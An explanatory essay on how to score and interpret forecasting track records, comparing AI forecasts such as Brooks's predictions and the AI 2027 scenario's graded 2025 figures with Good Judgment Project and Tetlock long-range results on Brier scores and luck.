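Brooks recognises that a "no earlier than" prediction can be technically correct and still misjudge the future. He predicted that a motorway lane reserved for driverless cars would appear no earlier than 2021. He marked this correct in 2021, then changed it to "too optimistic" a year later because nobody seemed to be working on one. He now calls his predictions about people on Mars "wildly optimistic", yet expects to mark them "not wrong" in 2032 and 2036. A count of his correct predictions would include those that were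 only technically correct as well as those that judged the future well.

In 2025 he added five predictions about the decade to the end of 2035. One is that the dexterity of robots in actual use will remain "pathetic" compared with human hands. Another is that language models that can explain the data behind their answers will be "key" to deployments that aren't annoying, dangerous or stupid. These predictions are harder to check because he will have to judge for himself whether words like "pathetic" and "key" apply.

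### From "What 2026 Looks Like" to *AI 2027*

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, writes his forecasts as stories. In August 2021 he posted *What 2026 Looks Like* on LessWrong, describing AI's progress year by year from 2022 to 2026. He was sometimes too cautious. He expected AI to play the negotiation game *Diplomacy* as well as human experts in 2025, but in November 2022 Meta announced a system that played at about human level. Stories like this are hard to score because a reviewer first has to decide which sentences are predictions.

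*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, included numbers, which made it easier to score. In February 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the scenario's forecasts for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). Kokotajlo and his co-authors had planned to compare the pace of real events with the pace in the scenario, then speed up or slow down the rest of the forecast to match.

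Their measure is a pace multiplier, which is 1 when progress matches the scenario and 0.5 when it is half as fast. In the scenario, the leading company is worth $500 billion by June 2025. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when *AI 2027* came out in April and $500 billion in October. By a rough calculation, the rise took six months instead of two, a multiplier of about a third.

| Forecast for 2025 | *AI 2027* | What happened |
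|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18bn | About $20bn |
| Leading company worth $500bn | June | October |
| Leading company's advantage over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The SWE-bench forecast was one of the largest misses. The best score was 72 per cent when the group made the forecast, and they expected it to rise by 13 percentage points, but it rose by 2.5. Respondents to the AI Digest survey also forecast too high a score on this benchmark. Revenue was slightly higher than in the scenario.

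### Why one set of results gives three averages

The AI Futures Project concluded that AI was progressing at roughly 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. But the 15 individual forecasts have a simple average of 75 per cent and a median of 84 per cent.

The difference comes from computing power, which had grown mostly on schedule. Seven of the 15 forecasts were about computing power, so it makes up almost half of the result when every forecast counts equally. The group instead calculated a figure for each category and combined these figures, so that computing power counted only once. This gave between 58 and 66 per cent, depending on how they combined the figures.

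For example, suppose the seven computing forecasts all had a multiplier of 1, and the other eight, spread over four categories, all had 0.5. The average of the 15 forecasts would be 0.73, while the average of the five categories would be 0.6.

The group had a good reason to give more weight to direct measures of AI ability. They are fairly sure how much computing power companies will have, but much less sure what AI will be able to do with it. The choice also did not favor them, since the lower figure makes their scenario look less accurate. But they could have avoided any question about the weights by publishing them along with the scenario.

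A mistake in a graph caused a similar problem. The group's published curve for METR's time horizon at 80 per cent success did not match their own model. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as a typical path from the model predicted, but 0.66 times as fast as the published curve predicted. A reviewer who follows the published forecast should use 0.66 as the main result and report 1.04 beside it, as the group did.

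*AI 2027* also estimated how much AI was speeding up AI research. The group later decided that its figure for early 2025 had been too high, partly because a randomised trial by METR found that experienced programmers took longer with AI tools than without them. By the end of 2025, the group's estimate had only reached about the level it had originally assumed for the start of the scenario. Most of this shortfall arose because the group misjudged the speedup at the time of the forecast.

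### What outsiders made of the grading

The group judged most of the scenario's descriptive passages to be on pace, but some of these were hardly predictions. They admitted that a long passage about how companies train AI systems was already true when they published it. They judged other passages by the general idea. For example, they had predicted that programming agents would take instructions through the workplace chat programs Slack and Teams. They found no especially large use of either, but thought the spirit of the prediction was correct because people were letting the agents work more independently.

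One reader objected that the scenario's wording was vague. It describes companies updating their models "frequently", which he had taken to mean every day or week. The group counted more frequent releases as a success, but he thought this deserved only a B or B minus. He also asked which company was supposed to be in the lead, since different companies were ahead in different areas.

Another reader, commenting on the AI Futures Project's post, questioned the 65 per cent figure. He gave less weight to the SWE-bench shortfall because OpenAI had since found faulty tests and leaked solutions in the benchmark. He also distrusted high scores, citing METR's finding that project maintainers would reject about half of the solutions that passed the benchmark's tests. But he thought programmers were getting more help from AI in early 2026 than a year before, which suggested faster progress. Correcting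 for these points could raise or lower the estimate.

The group's timelines lengthened during 2025. At the time of the grading, Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated programming was 2029, and his co-author Eli Lifland's was in the early 2030s. They did not expect to know by the end of 2026 whether the rapid acceleration in the scenario would begin in 2027.

They also named figures to watch in 2026, and the results so far are mixed. In the scenario, the leading company reaches $55 billion in annualised revenue that year, a figure Anthropic had passed by the third quarter. In a typical path from the group's original model, AI can by the end of the year complete tasks that would take a person about three working weeks, with 80 per cent success. The group warned that such horizons would become harder to measure, and METR's current tasks are far too short to test this forecast.

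### The State of AI Report's 69 grades

Every year since 2018, the State of AI Report has published up to ten predictions for the next twelve months, then marked each one a year later as a hit, a partial or a miss. Its page on past accuracy lists 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses (State of AI Report, 2026). The success rate is 48 per cent, or 57 per cent if a partial counts as half a hit.

In July 2026, the authors analysed the 59 predictions they had graded by then. With half credit for partials, they scored 75 per cent on what companies would build and sell, and 38 per cent each on investment and geopolitics. Those two subjects had four predictions each, so the low scores may be bad luck. They also found that they had often been right about the direction but too early about the date. In 2018, for example, they predicted that access to Asian chip companies would become part of the American–Chinese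 trade war within a year. This took longer than a year, so they count the prediction as a miss, whereas Kurzweil gave himself credit for predictions that he expected to come true a year or two late.

State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) gives a reason for every grade, so anyone can check them, and some of the hits look generous. In 2021, State of AI Report predicted that a small image-recognition model would match the accuracy of the best one with a tenth of its parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). It counted this as a hit on the basis of a model that had about a fifth of the parameters and scored 89.53 per cent, against the best model's 90.88. In 2023, it predicted that an AI-generated song would enter the American top ten or Spotify's top hits of 2024. For this hit it cited one song that had "already" done so and another that reached number 27 in Germany.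 Counting both predictions as misses would lower the success rate to 45 per cent.

The authors also say that they never edit a prediction after publishing it. But according to their own list, they broadened a 2023 prediction in the following year's report to cover a large AI company that "acquires or builds" a chip company. They then marked it as a hit, partly because large technology companies were building their own chips.

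### Ajeya Cotra and Gary Marcus

Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI forecasting, entered her predictions for 2025 in the AI Digest survey on 13 December 2024. When she reviewed them a year later, she found she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about AI companies' revenue. Hundreds of other people answered the same questions, so Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* could rank her and other well-known forecasters against them. Neither Brooks nor the State of AI Report has a comparison like this.

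Reviewers could score only ten of the survey's questions, which is too few to say much about one person's skill. Cotra has since made predictions for 2026, including that the longest time horizon METR reports, at 50 per cent success, will be 24 hours. That prediction may be difficult to settle, because METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

Cotra's best-known forecast, the 2020 report *Biological Anchors*, estimated when AGI would arrive by comparing the computing power needed to train AI with estimates based on biology. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the report correctly anticipated that larger models would keep improving, but its central date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible. By 2022, Cotra had moved her own estimate to 2040. Her revision suggests that the original date was too late, but nobody can score either date yet.

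Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, is one of the best-known critics of current AI. Brooks's first review cites a 2018 newspaper article in which Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis warned about the hype around deep learning. A general warning can't be scored, but Marcus has also offered bets on specific tasks. In 2022 he challenged Elon Musk to a $100,000 bet that AI would manage fewer than three of five tasks by 2029, but Musk did not accept.

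At the end of 2024, Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, on ten tasks, which include following the plot of a new film and writing books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027; otherwise, Marcus wins. These two challenges have produced one refusal and one open bet, so there is no result for or against Marcus. If AI can do seven of the tasks, Marcus will win even though Brundage was right about most of the list, so the judges should publish a verdict on each task as well as the winner.

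### Comparing the records

| Record | Wording | Judge | Completeness | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brooks | Mostly specific events, some vague | Brooks | All of the 2018 list, but the full tables ended in 2026 | None |
| *AI 2027* | 15 numerical forecasts and a story | The forecasters | A public spreadsheet of the numbers, and comments on most of the story | None for the graded items |
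| State of AI Report | One sentence per event | The forecasters | All 69 graded predictions, with reasons | None |
| Cotra, 2025 | Questions written by AI Digest | Cotra, using the survey's results | One year of questions | For the yes/no questions |
| Marcus and Brundage | Ten tasks | A panel | One open bet | None |

Cotra's record has the best design, because other people wrote the questions and scored everyone's answers by the same rules, but it is by far the shortest of the records with results. Brooks and the State of AI Report have kept up their records for eight years, which is probably harder than writing good criteria.

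Independent judging helps little when most predictions are still open. *Situational Awareness a Two Year Scorecard*, in which an outsider graded another forecaster's essay, lists three major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. Only the wrong one has a final result, because "on track" is itself the judge's forecast of how a prediction will turn out.

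The reviews of 2025 partly agree. The *AI 2027* group and Cotra both overestimated benchmark scores and underestimated revenue, though the group's revenue forecast was only slightly low. These results are not independent, because Lifland helped write both *AI 2027* and the survey that Cotra answered, and all the forecasts covered the same year and many of the same companies.

The success rates can't be compared, because the forecasters chose such different events. Suppose two people know that each of a set of events has a 20 per cent chance of happening. One predicts that every event will happen, hoping to say something interesting, and is right 20 per cent of the time. The other predicts that none will happen and is right 80 per cent of the time. The State of AI Report is closer to the first person, since it deliberately predicts unlikely events, and Brooks is closer to the second. If both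 people had written down 20 per cent for each event, they would have had the same average Brier score, 0.16, and a reviewer could have seen that they knew the same amount.

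## What a track record says about later forecasts

Readers of a scorecard usually want to know whether to trust the forecaster's next prediction. That prediction may cover a much longer period than the ones already scored, or a subject the forecaster hasn't been tested on. There is good evidence that accurate forecasters stay accurate on similar questions over similar periods, but much less evidence about forecasts decades ahead.

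### Accuracy that lasts from year to year

The best evidence that accuracy lasts comes from the Good Judgment Project, the team that won IARPA's tournament. It recruited several thousand volunteers to forecast world events and posed roughly 100 to 150 questions a year. After the first year, the project called the top 2 per cent superforecasters.

Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), a blogger's summary of Tetlock and Gardner's book about the project, reports a correlation of 0.65 between forecasters' accuracy in one year and the next. At that correlation, someone who was two standard deviations better than average in one year should be about 1.3 standard deviations better in the next. A top forecaster will therefore probably stay good but do somewhat worse, because an exceptional score usually includes some luck.

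About 70 per cent of the superforecasters kept that status the following year. If the first ranking had been pure luck and the cut-off had stayed at 2 per cent, only about one in fifty would have. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the best forecaster of the second year, Doug Lorch, had a Brier score of 0.14. Giving every possible answer the same chance would have scored 0.53. (The project used the version of the score that runs from 0 to 2.)

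*Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that the project's superforecasters stayed highly accurate for two years running, over hundreds of questions, instead of slipping back towards the average as expected. But the project also put them in teams with one another, where they shared news and asked questions more than other participants did, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters*. Their later scores therefore reflect this help as well as their own skill, and a forecaster who has a good year and then forecasts alone may slip back further.

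An organisation that wants good forecasts should probably still start with people who have forecast well before. In a review of research on finding skilled forecasters, Atanasov (2023) reports that a crowd's accuracy may depend more on the skill of its members than on how their forecasts are collected or combined.

However, the tournament's questions covered events only a few weeks to several months ahead, according to *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (2021), and most were about geopolitics. Skill at such questions does not guarantee accuracy on other subjects. For example, superforecasters in the 2022 tournament on existential risk badly underestimated AI's progress on benchmarks.

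### Forecasters who were lucky

The Good Judgment Project could tell skill from luck because it tested the same people again. If enough people make predictions, some will do very well by chance, and most readers hear about a forecaster only after a success.

Suppose 1,000 people guess the answers to ten yes/no questions, and yes and no are equally likely for each question. Each person has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right (1/2 to the tenth power), so about one of them should. About eleven should get at least nine right. Those eleven, like everyone else, should average five right on the next ten questions.

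Now suppose that ten of the 1,000 people have real skill and are right 80 per cent of the time, while the other 990 are guessing. Each skilled forecaster has about an 11 per cent chance of a perfect score (0.8^10), so about one of the ten should get one. About one of the guessers should too. A perfect record therefore raises the chance that a forecaster is skilled from 1 per cent to about 53 per cent. But that forecaster is still almost as likely to be a guesser, and should on average get only six or seven of the next ten predictions right.

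The same problem affects tests of AI forecasters. ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, and several systems take the test every two weeks. *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, a 2026 post by Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, quotes one superforecaster as saying that "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance". If 20 systems were no better than the superforecasters and each had an independent 5 per cent chance of appearing better, at least one would appear better 64 per cent of the time.

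By July 2026, several systems had scored about as well as superforecasters, which is harder to explain by luck than a single success. But systems built on similar models may make similar forecasts and get lucky together. The best check is to choose the forecaster first, whether a person or a system, and then look only at questions that resolve afterwards.

### What the 2022 tournament could test

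The Forecasting Research Institute hoped to use the short-term results of its 2022 tournament to judge the participants' estimates of catastrophic risks by 2100, which nobody can score for decades. If the people with the best short-term scores had mostly given low estimates of the long-term risks, readers would have had some reason to prefer low estimates.

The Forecasting Research Institute calculated the correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and their beliefs about each long-term risk. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The institute also divided the participants into four groups by accuracy to compare the groups' median estimates of the risks.

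The institute compared people's short-term accuracy with their opinions about 2100, and nobody knows yet which of those opinions are right, so this result doesn't show that short-term skill is useless for long-term forecasting. Skilled forecasters might be better at long-term questions too, but for now they disagree with one another about as much as everyone else does, so a reader can't use their records to choose between a high estimate and a low one.

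Nor does it rule out a modest link between accuracy and beliefs. Thirty-eight questions measure skill poorly, and luck in the scores pulls any correlation towards zero. If a share s of the variation in people's scores comes from lasting differences in skill and the rest is luck, then on average

measured correlation = true correlation × √s.

If s and the true correlation are both 0.3, the measured correlation would average 0.16. With 169 participants, chance alone can easily produce a correlation of up to about 0.15 in either direction, so the test would miss this link more than 40 per cent of the time. If the true correlation were 0.6, the measured correlation would be about 0.33, and the test would almost certainly detect it. The value of 0.3 for s is only a guess, but if it is roughly right, the result makes a strong link unlikely and does not rule out a weaker one.

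Accuracy also differed little between groups, so the participants may have been too similar in skill to reveal a link between skill and beliefs.

The questions that resolve in 2030 will allow a better test because they will add results and cover forecasts made five to eight years ahead.

### Why most old forecasts can't be scored

Muehlhauser (2019) concluded that it was difficult to learn much from forecasts made decades ago, even though scoring them might seem quicker than waiting for the results of new ones. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, he tried to score old forecasts for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that wanted to know how far to rely on forecasts of ten years or more.

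Many forecasts were too vague to judge. One from 1964 predicted that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but didn't specify how accurate they had to be. Another from the same year predicted a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. As Muehlhauser points out, this could have come true in different decades, depending on whether "wide" meant thousands, millions or billions of people.

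Even precise forecasts could be hard to check. One from 1967 predicted that about 232 million Americans would be aged 14 and over in 2000. Researchers later found two sources for the true figure, but the sources disagreed substantially, and one counted only people aged 15 and over.

Most of the forecasters gave no probabilities, and few had a reason to try hard. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with even the best-known studies had ever gone back to check the forecasts.

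Muehlhauser also commissioned a new study from the researchers behind a large review of old forecasts, whose methods he considered unusually transparent. The resulting 2018 report by Mullins covered forecasts on subjects ranging from satellite data rates to women's employment in Germany. The researchers registered their plan in advance but ended up using a slightly different set of documents. Muehlhauser found these results difficult to learn from too, partly because he wasn't convinced by the baseline meant to represent random guessing, which was needed to judge how hard the forecasts had been.

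### Forecasts reviewed after 25 years

Tetlock and colleagues avoided most of these problems in their long-range study, because the forecasters had given probabilities for precise events 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. The researchers counted people as experts if they had worked on the subject professionally. The others were mostly well-educated generalists. The table gives their Brier scores.

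| Subject | Years ahead | Share that happened | Experts | Non-experts | Always giving that share | Always saying "no change" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 5 | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| New nuclear powers | 10 | 10% | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| New nuclear powers | 25 | 12% | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Changed borders | 5 | 10% | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Changed borders | 10 | 13% | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
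| Changed borders | 25 | 23% | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.23 |

On average, people beat both simple rules over 10 and 25 years, even though the first rule used frequencies that nobody could have known in advance. This result is some of the best evidence that forecasting 25 years ahead is possible.

On nuclear weapons, the experts also kept their lead over the non-experts. Looking 25 years ahead, they gave an average chance of 72 per cent to the declarations that happened and 9 per cent to those that didn't, while the non-experts gave 52 and 13 per cent. When the experts put a chance above 50 per cent, they were wrong 23 per cent of the time, against 45 per cent for the non-experts, so they weren't simply predicting more declarations.

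Few people expected Sweden or Brazil to build a bomb, so the experts may have done well because the questions were easy. To check this, Tetlock and colleagues looked only at the countries that did declare themselves nuclear powers (India, Pakistan and North Korea), then added countries that had seemed likely to, such as Iran. The experts stayed ahead each time. But three countries are a small sample, and the experts may have held views that happened to suit that period.

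The study is weaker evidence that people who forecast well over five years will also do well over 25, because the periods overlap. When Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, the event counted towards the 5-year, 10-year and 25-year forecasts made in 1997, so anyone who had expected it gained on all three. A better test would compare accuracy over the first five years with accuracy on separate events in the following twenty.

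Tetlock and colleagues chose subjects that change slowly, such as borders, to give the forecasters a fair chance, and they describe the questions as easy and the period as calm. AI has changed much faster than borders do, so their results may be weak evidence about AI forecasts that look equally far ahead.

The researchers fitted a curve to the scores to estimate how accuracy would fall over longer periods. On that curve, after a little more than 50 years, forecasts of border changes would be no better than always saying 50 per cent. Experts on nuclear weapons would still do better than that after 100 years. Both estimates depend on scores from three points in time and assume that the world does not become more volatile.

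The researchers also asked the 34 people in 1997 how likely it was that someone would use nuclear weapons in combat:

| Within | Experts on nuclear weapons | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

The experts scored better over the first 25 years because they had given lower probabilities to a war that did not happen. But the two groups' estimates for 50 and 100 years are almost the same, so the experts' better score does not help a reader choose between those estimates. The 2022 tournament had the same problem with its forecasts for 2100.

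### Objections to relying on scores

Some critics say that scores favour whatever is easy to measure. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock partly agree in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), arguing that ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because feedback comes slowly and good short-term substitutes for the long-term outcome are hard to find.

*Forecasting AI Progress*, a 2020 research agenda by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues, gives an example of a successful forecast from computer chess. A well-known AI textbook plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965 and correctly predicted that a program would pass the human champion in 1997. No comparable measure exists for general intelligence in machines, which most people making long-term AI forecasts have tried to predict.

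Forecasters can score a vague prediction by naming a person to decide whether it came true, as the 2022 tournament did with Nick Bostrom for AGI. Muehlhauser warns that this can be expensive, and it means forecasters are partly predicting the judge's opinion. A forecaster's good results on benchmarks may be weak evidence that he can predict whether AI will transform society, but a commentator with no results has given readers even less reason to trust him on that question.

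Forecasters lose as much on the Brier score by being 20 points too cautious as by being 20 points overconfident. This counters another complaint, that scores reward caution because someone who stays close to 50 per cent never does terribly. Such a person never does well either. In a talk summarised by the Long Now Foundation, Tetlock said that people win tournaments only by being "justifiably decisive". His team made its averaged forecasts more extreme because, he explained, if everyone puts the chance of something at about 66 per cent, the true chance is probably higher.

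The complaint is much stronger for rare disasters. Someone who dismisses the risk of nuclear war will have an excellent score until one happens. If a nuclear war had broken out between 1997 and 2007, the experts' average Brier score on that question would have been 0.85 and the non-experts' 0.73, so the experts would have scored worse instead of better. That no war happened doesn't show that the experts' lower estimates were right. Even if the risk were 5 per cent every year, the world would have a 28 per cent chance of avoiding a nuclear war for 25 years (0.95^25).

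Tetlock and colleagues recommend the logarithmic score for forecasts about rare disasters, because it gives forecasters a stronger reason to take these risks seriously in advance. But until a disaster happens, the forecasters who gave it the lowest probability will still lead on this score. A reviewer should report forecasts about rare disasters separately and shouldn't treat a lead on them as evidence of much skill.

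Scores can also be unfair to people whose warnings work. Suppose a forecaster says there is a 60 per cent chance that attackers will use a known software flaw to shut down a hospital's computers this year. The hospital fixes the flaw and no attack happens. The warning may have prevented the attack, but the forecaster's squared gap is 0.36, while a colleague who said 5 per cent gets a better score of 0.0025.

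The forecaster could instead give two probabilities of an attack, 60 per cent if the hospital leaves the flaw alone and 5 per cent if the hospital fixes it. The reviewer then scores only the forecast whose condition was met. This hospital fixed the flaw, so the 60 per cent forecast remains untested. But if the forecaster gives paired forecasts for many hospitals, some will ignore the warning, and the reviewer can check how many of those were attacked. That check won't show how much the repairs helped, because hospitals that ignore warnings may be careless in other ways too.

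When a company forecasts its own sales or the release date of its next model, its staff can work to make the prediction come true. A reviewer can still score the forecast, but a correct forecast is evidence of good management as much as foresight, so it is a poor reason to trust the company's forecasts about its competitors.

### Questions to ask about a record

Someone who wants to use a track record to judge a new forecast can ask:

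- How many forecasters were there to choose from? If someone picked this one out of hundreds because of a good score, only the results since then are a fair test.
- How far ahead did the scored forecasts look? Accuracy over six months is weak support for a forecast about the next ten years.
- Did the successes have one cause, such as rapid progress in language models? If that progress slows, the forecaster's next predictions could all be wrong.
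- Is the new question on the same subject? Rodney Brooks's results are a good reason to listen to his next prediction about self-driving cars. They are a weaker reason to trust him on language models, where he admits he was lucky.
- Is the forecaster still working in the same way? A person may have left a strong team, and a developer may have replaced the AI model that earned the score.
- Does the long-term forecast fit the forecaster's short-term ones? If someone sees a 10 per cent chance of an event in five years and expects the risk to stay constant, the chance over 25 years should be 41 per cent (1 − 0.9^5). In Tetlock and colleagues' study, most people who gave at least 10 per cent for the first five years raised their later estimates too little. A reader can check this without waiting for the outcome.
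- What were the reasons? Tetlock and colleagues imagine two people in 1997 who each gave North Korea an 18 per cent chance of having nuclear weapons within ten years. One thought the regime had only a 20 per cent chance of surviving but would then be 90 per cent likely to build a bomb. The other gave it a 90 per cent chance of surviving and a 20 per cent chance of building one if it did. Their scores would be identical, but by 2007 the regime had survived and tested a bomb, so the first had misjudged its survival and the second its nuclear programme. A reader who wanted a new forecast of whether the regime would last should have preferred the second.
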